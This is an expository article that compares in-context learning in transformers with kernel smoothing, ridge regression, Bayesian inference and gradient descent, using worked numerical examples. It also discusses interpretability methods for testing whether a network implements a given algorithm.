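# In-context learning compared with kernel methods, Bayesian inference and gradient descent

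## In-context learning and the older ways of predicting from examples

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to carry out a new task from examples in its prompt, the sequence of words or numbers that a user supplies. The network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, but its answer changes when the examples change. The network is nearly always a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models.

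Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) brought the term "in-context learning" into wide use with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They typically gave the model between 10 and 100 worked examples of a task and then one unfinished case to complete. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises one that its training text already contained, and they meant the term to cover both.

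Statisticians have had methods for predicting from examples for two centuries, and researchers have tried to explain in-context learning by comparing it to three of them: kernel regression, Bayesian inference and gradient descent. These methods are simple enough to work through by hand on two examples, and they do not all give the same answer.

### Two prompts

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate the language version with French and English words:

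maison → house, chat → cat, chien →

A capable language model continues with "dog". The two complete pairs are demonstrations, and "chien" is the query, the new input that needs a label. A numerical prompt has the same shape:

1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →

If a prompt shows that 1 maps to 2 and 2 maps to 4, then asks for the output for 3, most people would answer 6, assuming the rule is doubling. But the rule "2 to the power of the input" also fits both demonstrations, and it gives 8. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes the general point that many functions agree on any finite set of demonstrations but disagree on the query, so a prediction always depends on both the prompt and a prior assumption about which rules are likely. A transformer acquires that assumption in training.

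Garg and colleagues also formally define in-context learning for a class of functions, such as all linear functions. Their definition uses a distribution over the class and a distribution over inputs. Each prompt has the form $(x_1, f(x_1), \dots, x_k, f(x_k), x_{\text{query}})$, where the function $f$ and the inputs are drawn at random from these distributions. A model in-context learns the class up to error $\varepsilon$ if its average error in predicting $f(x_{\text{query}})$ over such prompts is at most $\varepsilon$. The definition covers only the model's outputs, so two models that compute their answers in quite different ways can both satisfy it.

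### Task-trained models and pretrained language models

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on numerical prompts rather than text. It had 9.5 million parameters (weights). For each prompt they drew a random linear function of 20 variables, and the model had to predict each label from the input-label pairs before it. Training ran for 500,000 steps with 64 prompts per step, for a total of 32 million random functions. A transformer trained only on input-label pairs from one synthetic family is a task-trained model.

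GPT-3 is a pretrained language model with 175 billion parameters, trained to predict the next token of general text. Its training objective did not specifically involve demonstrations and queries, although Brown and colleagues point out that ordinary text sometimes contains the same small task several times in a row.

Most of the theory concerns task-trained models, even though researchers are mostly interested in pretrained language models. Task-trained models are easier to study because researchers generate the tasks themselves and so know the exact distribution behind every prompt. For linear functions, they can write down the best possible prediction and compare the model's prediction with it. Nobody can do that for internet text. However, a finding about a task-trained model may not apply to a pretrained one. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, a central paper on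 task-trained models, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) expected their results to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

### What a transformer computes

A transformer works on tokens. In a language model these are words or pieces of words, and in the numerical experiments they are vectors of numbers. Studies lay out the examples differently. Garg and colleagues gave each input and each label its own token, while von Oswald and colleagues joined each input and its label into a single token $(x_i, y_i)$ and wrote the query as $(x_{\text{query}}, 0)$, with a zero in place of the label.

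The model turns each token into a vector and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector already there, so at any depth a token's vector is the sum of its original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Layers come in two kinds. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each token's vector separately. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, so a demonstration can affect the prediction at the query only through attention. In a language model, a token receives information only from itself and the tokens before it, so a query at the end of the prompt can still use every demonstration.

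An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. One head multiplies each token's vector $h_i$ by three learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query vector $q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key vector $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value vector $v_i = W_V h_i$. (The "query vector" belongs to the machinery of attention, and every token has one. "Query" alone means the new input to be labelled.) To update the last token, marked with a star, the head takes the dot product of $q_*$ with each key. These scores determine how much of each value goes into the output. In softmax attention, the standard form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) set out in *Attention Is All You Need*, the output is

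$$o_* = \sum_i \frac{\exp(q_* \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_j \exp(q_* \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}\, v_i$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to one. The factor $\sqrt{d_k}$ is there for the sake of training. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push nearly all the weight onto one token, where the gradients that training depends on become tiny.

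Linear attention, which von Oswald and colleagues analyse, leaves out the exponential and the division:

$$o_* = \sum_i (q_* \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

In both forms a further learned matrix multiplies the output before the head adds it to the residual stream.

The two forms behave differently on the small numerical prompt. If the scores are simply products of inputs, the query 3 scores 3 with the first demonstration and 6 with the second. Linear attention then weights the two labels in the ratio 1 to 2, while softmax attention weights them in the ratio $e^3$ to $e^6$, or about 1 to 20. Doubling all the scores leaves the linear ratio unchanged, as any rescaling would, but changes the softmax ratio to about 1 to 400. As *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) points out, training can therefore narrow or widen the window of demonstrations that a softmax head draws on just by rescaling its scores.

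### The standard predictors

From here on, the data are the demonstrations $(x_1, y_1) = (1, 2)$ and $(x_2, y_2) = (2, 4)$, and the query is $x_* = 3$.

**Kernel smoother.** A kernel $k(x, x')$ is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Strictly, a kernel has to be symmetric and positive semi-definite, meaning that a table of its scores for any set of inputs has no negative eigenvalues. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, note that attention meets the definition only loosely: its query and key matrices differ, so swapping two tokens can change their score. A kernel smoother, or Nadaraya-Watson estimator after the two statisticians who proposed it in 1964, averages the known labels with the kernel as the weight:

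$$\hat{y}_* = \frac{\sum_i k(x_*, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_j k(x_*, x_j)}$$

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as an early precursor of attention, and it clearly resembles the softmax formula. With the kernel $\exp(xx')$, the weights are proportional to $e^3 \approx 20$ and $e^6 \approx 403$, so the second label gets 95% of the total weight and the prediction is about 3.9. The choice of kernel matters, though not hugely in this case. The commonly used Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-(x - x')^2/2\sigma^2)$, gives about 3.6 when the width $\sigma$ is 1.

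**Least squares.** Legendre published this method first and Gauss later justified it, as Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) recount in their review *Context-Adaptive Inference*. It assumes that the label is a linear function of the input and picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error. With the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $y$, the solution is

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y, \qquad \hat{y}_* = x_*^\top \hat{w}$$

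provided that the inverse exists. For a line through the origin with a single input variable, this reduces to $\hat{w} = \sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2$. Here that is $(2 + 8)/(1 + 4) = 2$, and the prediction is 6.

**Ridge regression.** Least squares can overreact when labels are noisy or demonstrations are few. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large coefficients, $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$, to the squared error, and the solution becomes

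$$\hat{w}_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the slope shrinks to $10/(5 + 1) = 5/3$, and the prediction is 5. The penalty makes the prediction worse if the rule is doubling and the labels contain no noise, but it helps on average over many noisy problems with moderate slopes.

**Kernel ridge regression.** This is ridge regression with a kernel in place of the dot product between inputs, which lets it fit curves as well as straight lines. Let $K$ be the table of kernel scores between every pair of demonstrations, and $k_*$ the list of scores between the query and each demonstration. Then

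$$\hat{y}_* = k_*^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y$$

With the plain product $xx'$ as the kernel and $\lambda = 1$, this is ordinary ridge regression in another notation, and it gives 5 again.

A smoother uses only the scores in $k_*$. Kernel ridge regression also uses $K$, which lets it correct for overlap between demonstrations. For example, if the prompt contains the pair (1, 2) ten times and (2, 4) once, the smoother with kernel $\exp(xx')$ counts each copy separately, and its prediction falls from 3.9 to 3.3. Least squares still predicts 6, because repeating a point doesn't change the line through both points. Ridge regression's prediction rises to 5.6, closer to 6, because the penalty has less effect when there is more data.

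Many papers call the smoother "kernel regression", including *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* by Han, Wang and colleagues (2023). Others use the same name for kernel ridge regression, such as *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* by Turnbull and Simon (2026). The two methods can give different predictions from the same examples. With the same kernel $\exp(xx')$ and a penalty of 1, kernel ridge regression fits a mixture of the exponential curves $e^x$ and $e^{2x}$ to the two points and predicts about 11.0 at the query, while the smoother predicts 3.9.

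**Posterior predictive.** Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before any data arrive. It then reweights the hypotheses by how well they account for the data. The posterior predictive is the resulting forecast, an average over all the hypotheses with the new weights. If $C$ stands for the demonstrations and $\tau$ for a possible task,

$$p(y_* \mid C, x_*) = \int p(y_* \mid x_*, \tau)\, p(\tau \mid C)\, d\tau$$

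Suppose that the label is $wx$ plus normal noise of variance 1, and that the prior on the slope $w$ is a standard normal distribution. The probability of a slope, given the two demonstrations, is then proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,w^2 + (2 - w)^2 + (4 - 2w)^2\,\right]\right)$$

The bracket is the sum of the two squared errors and the square of the slope, which is what ridge regression with penalty 1 minimises. So the most probable slope is 5/3. This distribution is normal, so 5/3 is also its mean, and the mean prediction is 5.

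That match always holds. As Zhao explains, a normal prior of variance $\tau^2$ on each coefficient and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ give the ridge prediction with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. (Here $\tau$ is a number, no longer a task.) The same holds for kernels. Gaussian process regression puts a prior on whole functions and uses the kernel as the covariance between their values. If the prior has mean zero, the mean prediction equals that of kernel ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) covers this equivalence at length. So if a model answers 5 in the small example, we can't tell from that answer whether ridge regression or Bayesian inference describes it better.

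The Bayesian forecast is a full distribution, here with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 1.6, while ridge regression gives a single number. Their agreement also depends on the prior. If the only possible slopes are 1 and 2, with equal prior probability, the slope of 2 fits the demonstrations perfectly and ends up with 92% of the weight. The Bayesian mean is then about 5.8, while ridge regression with penalty 1 still gives 5.

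**Gradient descent** is a way of reaching a fit rather than a separate kind of fit. It starts from initial coefficients $w$ and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the error $L$ fastest: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The resulting prediction depends on the initial coefficients and the number of steps.

### Where the predictions part

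For a given set of inputs, the mean predictions from all these formulas except the two-slope prior are weighted sums of the labels. *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning* (Shen, Cloninger and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to compare the weights of least squares with those of a smoother. The weights for the two-point data set are as follows.

| Predictor | Weight on label 2 | Weight on label 4 | Prediction at 3 |
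|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel smoother, kernel exp(xx′) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.9 |
| Least squares through the origin | 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Bayesian mean, standard normal prior, unit noise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Kernel ridge regression, kernel exp(xx′), penalty 1 | −12.3 | 8.9 | 11.0 |

The smoother's weights are positive and sum to one, so its prediction is an average of the labels and stays within their range, here 2 to 4, for any positive kernel and any query. For a query of 100, least squares gives 200, while the smoother gives at most 4. The other predictors don't have this limit because their weights need not sum to one, and one of the weights in the last row is negative.

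The comparisons therefore predict different behaviour, and experiments can distinguish some of them. A model that answers 6 to this prompt is doing more than averaging the labels, so a single smoother over the labels cannot fully account for its answer. Softmax attention could still be part of the explanation, since a transformer has many heads and layers, and a head can average something other than the raw labels.

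### Three meanings of "kernel"

In this literature the word "kernel" can refer to three different things.

So far, "kernel" has meant a function that compares items within one prompt, either the query with each demonstration or the demonstrations with one another. Shen and colleagues use the word this way, as do most papers that liken attention to a smoother. Zhao cautions against taking even this analogy too literally. A classical kernel is a fixed function of the inputs, whereas attention compares vectors that earlier layers have mixed with information from the rest of the prompt.

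Turnbull and Simon use a kernel to compare whole prompts, rather than the demonstrations within a prompt. They write each prompt as one long vector, so the small example becomes (1, 2, 2, 4, 3), and use the prompt's correct answer as its label. Kernel ridge regression on a large collection of these prompts then predicts the answer to a new one, without a transformer. Turnbull and Simon found that this method can handle linear tasks that were absent from its training set. During part of training, its predictions come close to those of ridge regression on the new prompt's demonstrations, although the method never applies ridge regression to them directly.

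The third meaning is the neural tangent kernel, which scores two inputs as similar when a small change to the network's weights would shift its outputs on both in a similar way. It is the dot product of the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the weights. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) credits Jacot and colleagues with proving in 2018 that, for ordinary feed-forward networks, this kernel approaches a fixed function as the layers grow infinitely wide. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains that training a very wide network therefore comes close to gradient descent with a fixed kernel, which is much easier to analyse. Because the tangent kernel describes how weights change during training, and in-context learning doesn't change them, results about the kernel are relevant to how a model might acquire in-context learning,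 but only indirectly to what it computes from a given prompt.

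## What it means to say that a network runs an algorithm

Suppose a transformer answers 5 to the prompt 1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 also gives 5, so a paper might report that the model "does ridge regression". That phrase can mean at least six different claims, which need different evidence. In the table, X is any algorithm.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. The model's outputs match those of X on familiar inputs | A comparison on new prompts from the training distribution |
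| 2. They also match on unfamiliar inputs | A comparison out of distribution, for example on larger inputs |
| 3. Some setting of the weights makes the network compute what X computes | A construction that gives the weights, or a proof that they exist |
| 4. Training reaches such a setting | A proof about training, or repeated training runs |
| 5. The model's intermediate states correspond to the steps of X, and changing them has the effect that X predicts | Experiments that alter the internal states |
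| 6. The same correspondence holds in pretrained language models | The same experiments on those models |

A model whose outputs match those of X has a functional match with it. An algorithmic match also requires the intermediate steps to correspond.

### Same outputs, different steps

Two methods can give identical predictions on familiar inputs and very different ones elsewhere. For example, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, starting from a slope of zero with a step size of 1/6, gives a slope of $\sum x_i y_i / 6$. If the demonstrations' inputs are 1 and 2, ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives the same slope, $\sum x_i y_i / (1 + 4 + 1)$, whatever the labels are. But if the inputs are 2 and 4, with labels 4 and 8, the gradient step predicts 20 at the query 3 and ridge regression predicts about 5.7.

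*Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) describes a similar case in robotics, a comparison of learned walking controllers with simple oscillators that ignore the robot's sensors. The oscillators were competitive on the usual benchmarks. They also kept working under sensor noise, which made the learned controllers perform much worse.

Even a match on every possible input leaves the steps open. Selection sort and insertion sort both put any list in order. Selection sort finds the smallest remaining item and swaps it into the next place. Insertion sort takes the items in turn and slots each one into position among those before it. On the list 4, 3, 1, 2 they go through different states:

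| | Selection sort | Insertion sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 3 1 2 | 4 3 1 2 |
| After pass 1 | 1 3 4 2 | 3 4 1 2 |
| After pass 2 | 1 2 4 3 | 1 3 4 2 |
| After pass 3 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |

The neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels for describing such a system. The computational level is the function the system computes, which here is sorting. The algorithmic level is the steps it follows, and the implementational level is the physical device that carries them out. The two sorting algorithms are the same at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level.

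In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn draws a closely related distinction for theories of the mind. A theory is weakly equivalent to a person if it only accounts for the person's observed inputs and outputs, and strongly equivalent if it also gives the algorithm that produces them. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) match weak equivalence to Marr's computational level and strong equivalence to the algorithmic level. They add that Pylyshyn's full standard also requires the same basic operations, which they consider too strict for comparing a transformer with a brain. An algorithmic match doesn't require the same basic operations, so a transformer could run gradient descent even though it has to build each step out of attention and multilayer perceptrons.

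Psychologists usually can't watch the steps of a mental process directly, so they look for indirect signs. Pylyshyn describes an experiment in which Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a few letters and then say whether a given letter was among them. Each extra letter in memory slowed "yes" and "no" answers by the same amount, which suggests that people check the whole list even after finding a match. Timing would also distinguish insertion sort from selection sort, because on four items already in order, insertion sort needs three comparisons and selection sort needs six.

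This method is of little use with a standard transformer, which does the same amount of computation for any two prompts of the same length. However, researchers can read and change every number inside the transformer.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

A construction can prove that an architecture can run a given algorithm, but the same architecture may also be able to run competing ones. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote by hand the weights of several transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Some of these transformers sort the list and check the result, while others look for duplicates. Because weights exist for both methods, a construction for one doesn't show which method a trained model would use.

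A proof that training reaches suitable weights is stronger evidence, but it often concerns a simplified network and shows only that the final predictions equal those of X. Other weights might give the same predictions by different steps. If training provably ends at the hand-built weights themselves, the steps are also known for that network, but not for a deeper one or one trained on text.

### Swapping intermediate states

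One way to look for an algorithm's steps in a network is to train a small model, called a probe, to read some quantity off the network's internal states. If a probe can recover the least-squares slope, for instance, the states contain that information, but the network might not use it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

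Their alternative rests on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. Both the algorithm and the network count as causal models, with variables that depend on one another. The algorithm abstracts the network if its variables can be paired with parts of the network so that changing a variable and changing its partner have corresponding effects. The basic experiment is the interchange intervention, which Geiger and colleagues explain with a network that adds three numbers:

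1. State a hypothesis. Perhaps the network first adds $x$ and $y$, and then adds $z$ to that sum.
2. Pick a location in the network, such as a group of neurons in one layer, that might hold the sum $x + y$.
3. Run the network on a second input, (4, 5, 6), and save the activations at that location.
4. Run it on the original input, (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the location with the saved activations.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm. The sum 4 + 5 replaces 1 + 2, so the answer becomes 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

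If the network also outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed one test. A single swap proves little, because a network that first adds $y$ and $z$ would also give 12, as 1 + 11. With (4, 5, 7) as the second input, the two hypotheses predict 12 and 13 respectively. Researchers therefore run many swaps and test a location for each variable in the algorithm.

The same kind of intervention distinguishes the two sorting algorithms. Suppose that after the first pass someone overwrites the list in both programs with 3, 4, 1, 2. Insertion sort still finishes with 1, 2, 3, 4. Selection sort never revisits the first position, so it finishes with 3, 1, 2, 4.

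For in-context learning, a researcher could look for a state that holds the current slope. With a step size of 0.1 on the small data set, gradient descent from zero produces slopes of 1, 1.5 and 1.75. If the researcher replaces the slope of 1 with 3, the next slope should be 2.5. If no state in the network behaves this way, the network is not running those steps, however well its final answers fit.

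*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies the method to Alpaca, a language model tuned to follow instructions. It measures success by interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

### The triviality objection

These experiments depend on a mapping between the network and the algorithm, and philosophers have long worried that if the mapping is loose enough, saying that a system runs an algorithm becomes empty. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Because the rock is never in exactly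 the same physical state twice, Putnam can divide its history into seven one-minute stages and label them A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Under that labelling, the rock has gone through the automaton's states in the right order. The philosopher Shagrir recounts John Searle's similar claim that, on this view, the wall behind him implements the WordStar word processor.

Chalmers replied that a mapping has to support counterfactuals, meaning that if the system had been in another state, it would have moved to the state that the automaton's rules require. Putnam's labels cover only what the rock did during those seven minutes.

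This reply needed strengthening, because Chalmers showed that a system with the right outputs can satisfy all the counterfactuals of a simple automaton if it also keeps a record of its inputs and contains a dial with enough settings. With such a record and dial, a machine that always outputs zero would implement an algorithm that tests whether each number is prime and outputs zero regardless. Chalmers therefore required states with separate parts that can vary independently and affect one another as the algorithm specifies.

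Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, disputes the appeal to counterfactuals and defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, in which every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run over a limited time. This may matter for theories of consciousness, but it matters less for in-context learning, where the aim is to know what a model would do with a different prompt.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raised a more serious problem for interpretability in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Single neurons rarely correspond to an algorithm's variables, so researchers usually rotate a layer's activations before making a swap. They proved that if any reversible transformation is allowed, however complicated, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task, under fairly mild conditions. One condition is that each layer preserves all the information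 about the input. The resulting mappings pass the interchange tests, so requiring counterfactuals of this kind does not rule them out.

Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments on language models, using the task of working out who receives something in a sentence about two named people. With a flexible mapping, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights, which could not do the task. Linear mappings came close to full accuracy only on a fully trained model. Restricting the mapping to linear ones therefore helps, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and some networks seem not to.

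Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that even these contrived mappings count as implementation in a minimal sense, but deny that they explain much. A good explanation should also predict what the system does in new cases, and a mapping fitted to one set of inputs may fail on others. For in-context learning, a convincing test would use a simple mapping, check it on prompts not used to fit it, and try the same procedure on an untrained network.

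### When the match is only approximate

Trained networks almost never match an algorithm exactly, and it isn't always clear what an exact match would be. Geiger and colleagues give the example of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from random samples of the data. The name covers many procedures, including Adam, a popular version with its own rule for updating the parameters. Even Adam leaves the learning rate to the user. Two programs can therefore use the same algorithm at one level of detail and different algorithms at another. The claim that a model runs gradient descent is much easier to satisfy if it doesn't specify the step size, the number of steps or the starting point.

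Very different methods can also produce nearly identical predictions. After ten steps of size 0.1, gradient descent predicts 5.994 on the small data set, while least squares predicts 6. A model whose prediction is within 1% of one is about equally close to the other. Comparing more decimal places may help, but the intermediate states are more informative, because gradient descent produces a sequence of improving slopes, whereas the direct formula calculates the final slope in one step.

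A network with an interchange accuracy of 90% might run the proposed algorithm with occasional mistakes, or it might run a different algorithm that usually responds to swaps in the same way. Geiger and colleagues point out that a simpler description with a few errors may predict new behaviour better than one with exceptions added until it fits perfectly.

### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

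Sun and Toneva tried to avoid some of these difficulties by testing whether two networks share an interpretation, without first specifying it. Their method makes variants of each network by altering components that don't contribute to its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a network's internal representations are closer to its own variant's or to the other network's. Representations are close if a linear transformation turns one into the other with little error. If the two networks work in the same way, the variant and the other network should each be closer about half the time, and the score is 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

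For the task of checking a list of ten numbers, Sun and Toneva made 100 networks from each of six hand-written solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Similarity scores were high for pairs of networks with the same solution. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group but 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the method detected a difference that measuring accuracy would not have revealed.

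The test also gave sensible results on pretrained language models. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models and the Pythia family use different internal circuits to identify who receives something in a sentence. Sun and Toneva found average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Evidence about the steps in one language model may therefore not carry over to another that does the same task. However, the test depends on finding the irrelevant components correctly, and a high score doesn't show which algorithm the networks share. Sun and Toneva also argue that whether two interpretations are equivalent depends on the chosen level of abstraction, as it does with gradient descent and Adam.

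### The case for as-if explanations

A functional match is often enough. An as-if explanation describes a model as behaving as if it ran algorithm X, without specifying how the model gets its answers. If a model behaves like ridge regression over a wide range of prompts, a researcher can use a one-line formula to predict its answers and estimate its errors. Such an explanation also avoids the triviality objection, because the inputs and outputs are fixed in advance and nobody has to choose a mapping for the internal states.

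A model can predict people's behaviour without sharing the mechanism that produces it, and Centaur is a good example. Binz and colleagues made Centaur by further training a language model on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Richardson and colleagues report that it predicts people's behaviour on new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. Yet it often still fits people's choices after researchers remove the task instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it doesn't use the instructions as people do.

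An as-if explanation may fail outside the range of inputs it was tested on, as we saw with the gradient step and ridge regression when the inputs changed from 1 and 2 to 2 and 4. It also doesn't predict what will happen if someone edits an internal state. Geiger and colleagues add that people often want to know how a system will behave after further training. They expect researchers will need to understand how the system learns, as well as the algorithm it currently runs, to answer that.

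## Attention as weighted averaging with a kernel

Softmax attention and the kernel smoother have the same formula, with different names for the parts. Write the kernel as $\kappa$, to keep it apart from the key vectors $k_i$, and let

$$\kappa(q_*, k_i) = \exp(q_* \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})$$

The output of one softmax head is then

$$o_* = \frac{\sum_i \kappa(q_*, k_i)\, v_i}{\sum_j \kappa(q_*, k_j)}$$

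Attention has the form of a Nadaraya-Watson smoother, with value vectors in place of labels. Tsai and colleagues described this correspondence in 2019 and used it to classify the attention variants then in use. Their general definition of attention also includes a filter that determines which tokens enter the sum, such as the mask that prevents a language model from attending to later tokens.

A single attention head is exactly a kernel smoother whatever its weights, even if they are random, so this identity alone can't explain how a model learns from demonstrations.

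Suppose each demonstration is a single token $(x_i, y_i)$ and the query is $(x_*, 0)$. To average the labels, a head needs a value matrix that copies the label, and query and key matrices that use only the input. If the query and key matrices leave the input unchanged, the kernel is $\exp(xx')$, and the head predicts 3.9 for the prompt 1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →. This is a construction, the third of the six claims in the table.

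The head must also exclude the query's own token, which has a zero where its label should be. In the small example, that token scores 3 × 3 = 9, more than either demonstration, and including it would lower the prediction to about 0.2. Theorists either leave the token out of the sum or give the head a way to suppress it.

### Dot products and distances

A smoother usually gives more weight to nearby points, but a dot product doesn't measure distance. Leaving out the factor $\sqrt{d_k}$, the two are related by

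$$\exp(q \cdot k) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert q - k\rVert^2\right)\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert q\rVert^2\right)\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert k\rVert^2\right)$$

The middle factor is the same for every demonstration, so it cancels when the head divides by the total, but the last factor remains. *DiScoFormer* (2025), a paper on estimating probability densities with transformers, therefore describes a head as a Gaussian smoother that gives extra weight to long key vectors.

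This explains why the kernel $\exp(xx')$ gave 3.9 in the small example and the Gaussian kernel gave 3.6. The effect is more serious at the query 1, where the kernel $\exp(xx')$ puts 73% of the weight on the other demonstration and predicts about 3.5, even though the prompt contains the pair 1 → 2. If all the keys have the same length, the extra factor cancels too, and the head is exactly a Gaussian smoother. Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Local Linear Attention* that this is the case in transformers that normalise their queries and keys.

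### Where a transformer departs from a smoother

Attention's similarity scores are not symmetric. Kernel ridge regression relies on a symmetric kernel, but a smoother needs only positive scores. Tsai and colleagues tested how much symmetry matters by forcing the query and key matrices to be equal. Their translation model's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, fell only from 33.98 to 33.78. A separate model's perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, improved slightly, from 24.10 to 24.01. Positivity mattered much more, since training failed to converge on either task when the kernel was a plain dot product, which can be negative.

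**A kernel that changes with the prompt.** After the first layer, the similarity of two inputs can depend on the rest of the prompt. *Ghost in the Kernel* (Liu and Zhou, 2026) defines similarity as the product of a comparison of two tokens and a comparison of their contexts, and gives the example of a word whose meaning depends on context. If the kernel can change in any way from prompt to prompt, it can produce almost any set of positive weights, so the kernel description predicts little until someone specifies how the kernel changes.

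In ordinary text, an input and its label are separate tokens, so a head that matches a query to the earlier word "chat" retrieves the value vector at "chat", not the label "cat" in the next token. An earlier layer must first copy information about the input into the label's token. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, tested a harder version of this problem, in which each reward arrived 16 steps after the choice that produced it. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the history) to 1 (matching the Bayesian forecast), one-layer transformers scored below 0.01 and the best two-layer ones scored about 0.9.

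A layer with several heads multiplies each head's output by a learned matrix and adds the results, so some contributions can be negative. Suppose that one head in the small example attends only to the nearest demonstration and returns 4, while another averages both labels and returns 3. Three times the first minus twice the second is 6, the answer that doubling gives. But the multipliers 3 and −2 work only for this query. At a query of 4 they would have to be 5 and −4, and the learned matrices are fixed, so they can't change with the query.

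An attention head's output is only one term in the residual stream, and the multilayer perceptrons transform the sum nonlinearly, so the model's final prediction need not be an average of anything in the prompt.

Transformers usually add information about each token's position, so the kernel compares positions as well as content. The order of the demonstrations can then affect the prediction, whereas a classical smoother gives the same answer in any order. Tsai and colleagues found that adding position vectors to token vectors, as the original transformer did, gave a perplexity of 30.97 on text, while multiplying a kernel for content by a kernel for position reduced it to 24.28.

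When attention layers are stacked, the second layer averages vectors that already include the first layer's averages, and it computes its weights from those same vectors. Once the keys contain label information, the weights depend on the labels, so the prediction is no longer a weighted sum of the labels with fixed weights. Stacked smoothers are therefore not generally equivalent to a single smoother with a fixed kernel.

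### How training sets the width of the average

The identity is most useful for a single layer, where it turns a question about weights into the familiar question of how wide a smoother's average should be. Statisticians call this width the bandwidth. A wide average cancels more noise but includes distant points whose true values may be quite different.

Collins and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, worked out which bandwidth is best for one softmax head. They fixed the value matrix so that the head averages labels, and combined the query and key matrices into a single matrix $M$:

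$$\hat{y}_* = \frac{\sum_i y_i \exp(x_i^\top M x_*)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j^\top M x_*)}$$

A larger $M$ gives a narrower average. The best scale of $M$ depends on the ratio $\Lambda = nL^2/\sigma^2$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $L$ is the steepest slope of the target functions (their Lipschitz constant) and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. For functions made of two linear pieces joined at a kink, with inputs in $d$ dimensions spread evenly over a sphere, the best scale grows at least as fast as $\Lambda^{1/(d+2)}$ and no faster than $\Lambda^{2/(d+2)}$. So the average should be narrower for steeper functions, less noisy labels or longer prompts. If every target function is constant, the best head gives all the demonstrations equal weight.

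The theorem describes the weights with the lowest average error, but it doesn't prove that training finds them. In experiments with five-dimensional inputs, the trained weights did change as predicted when the slope, noise or prompt length changed.

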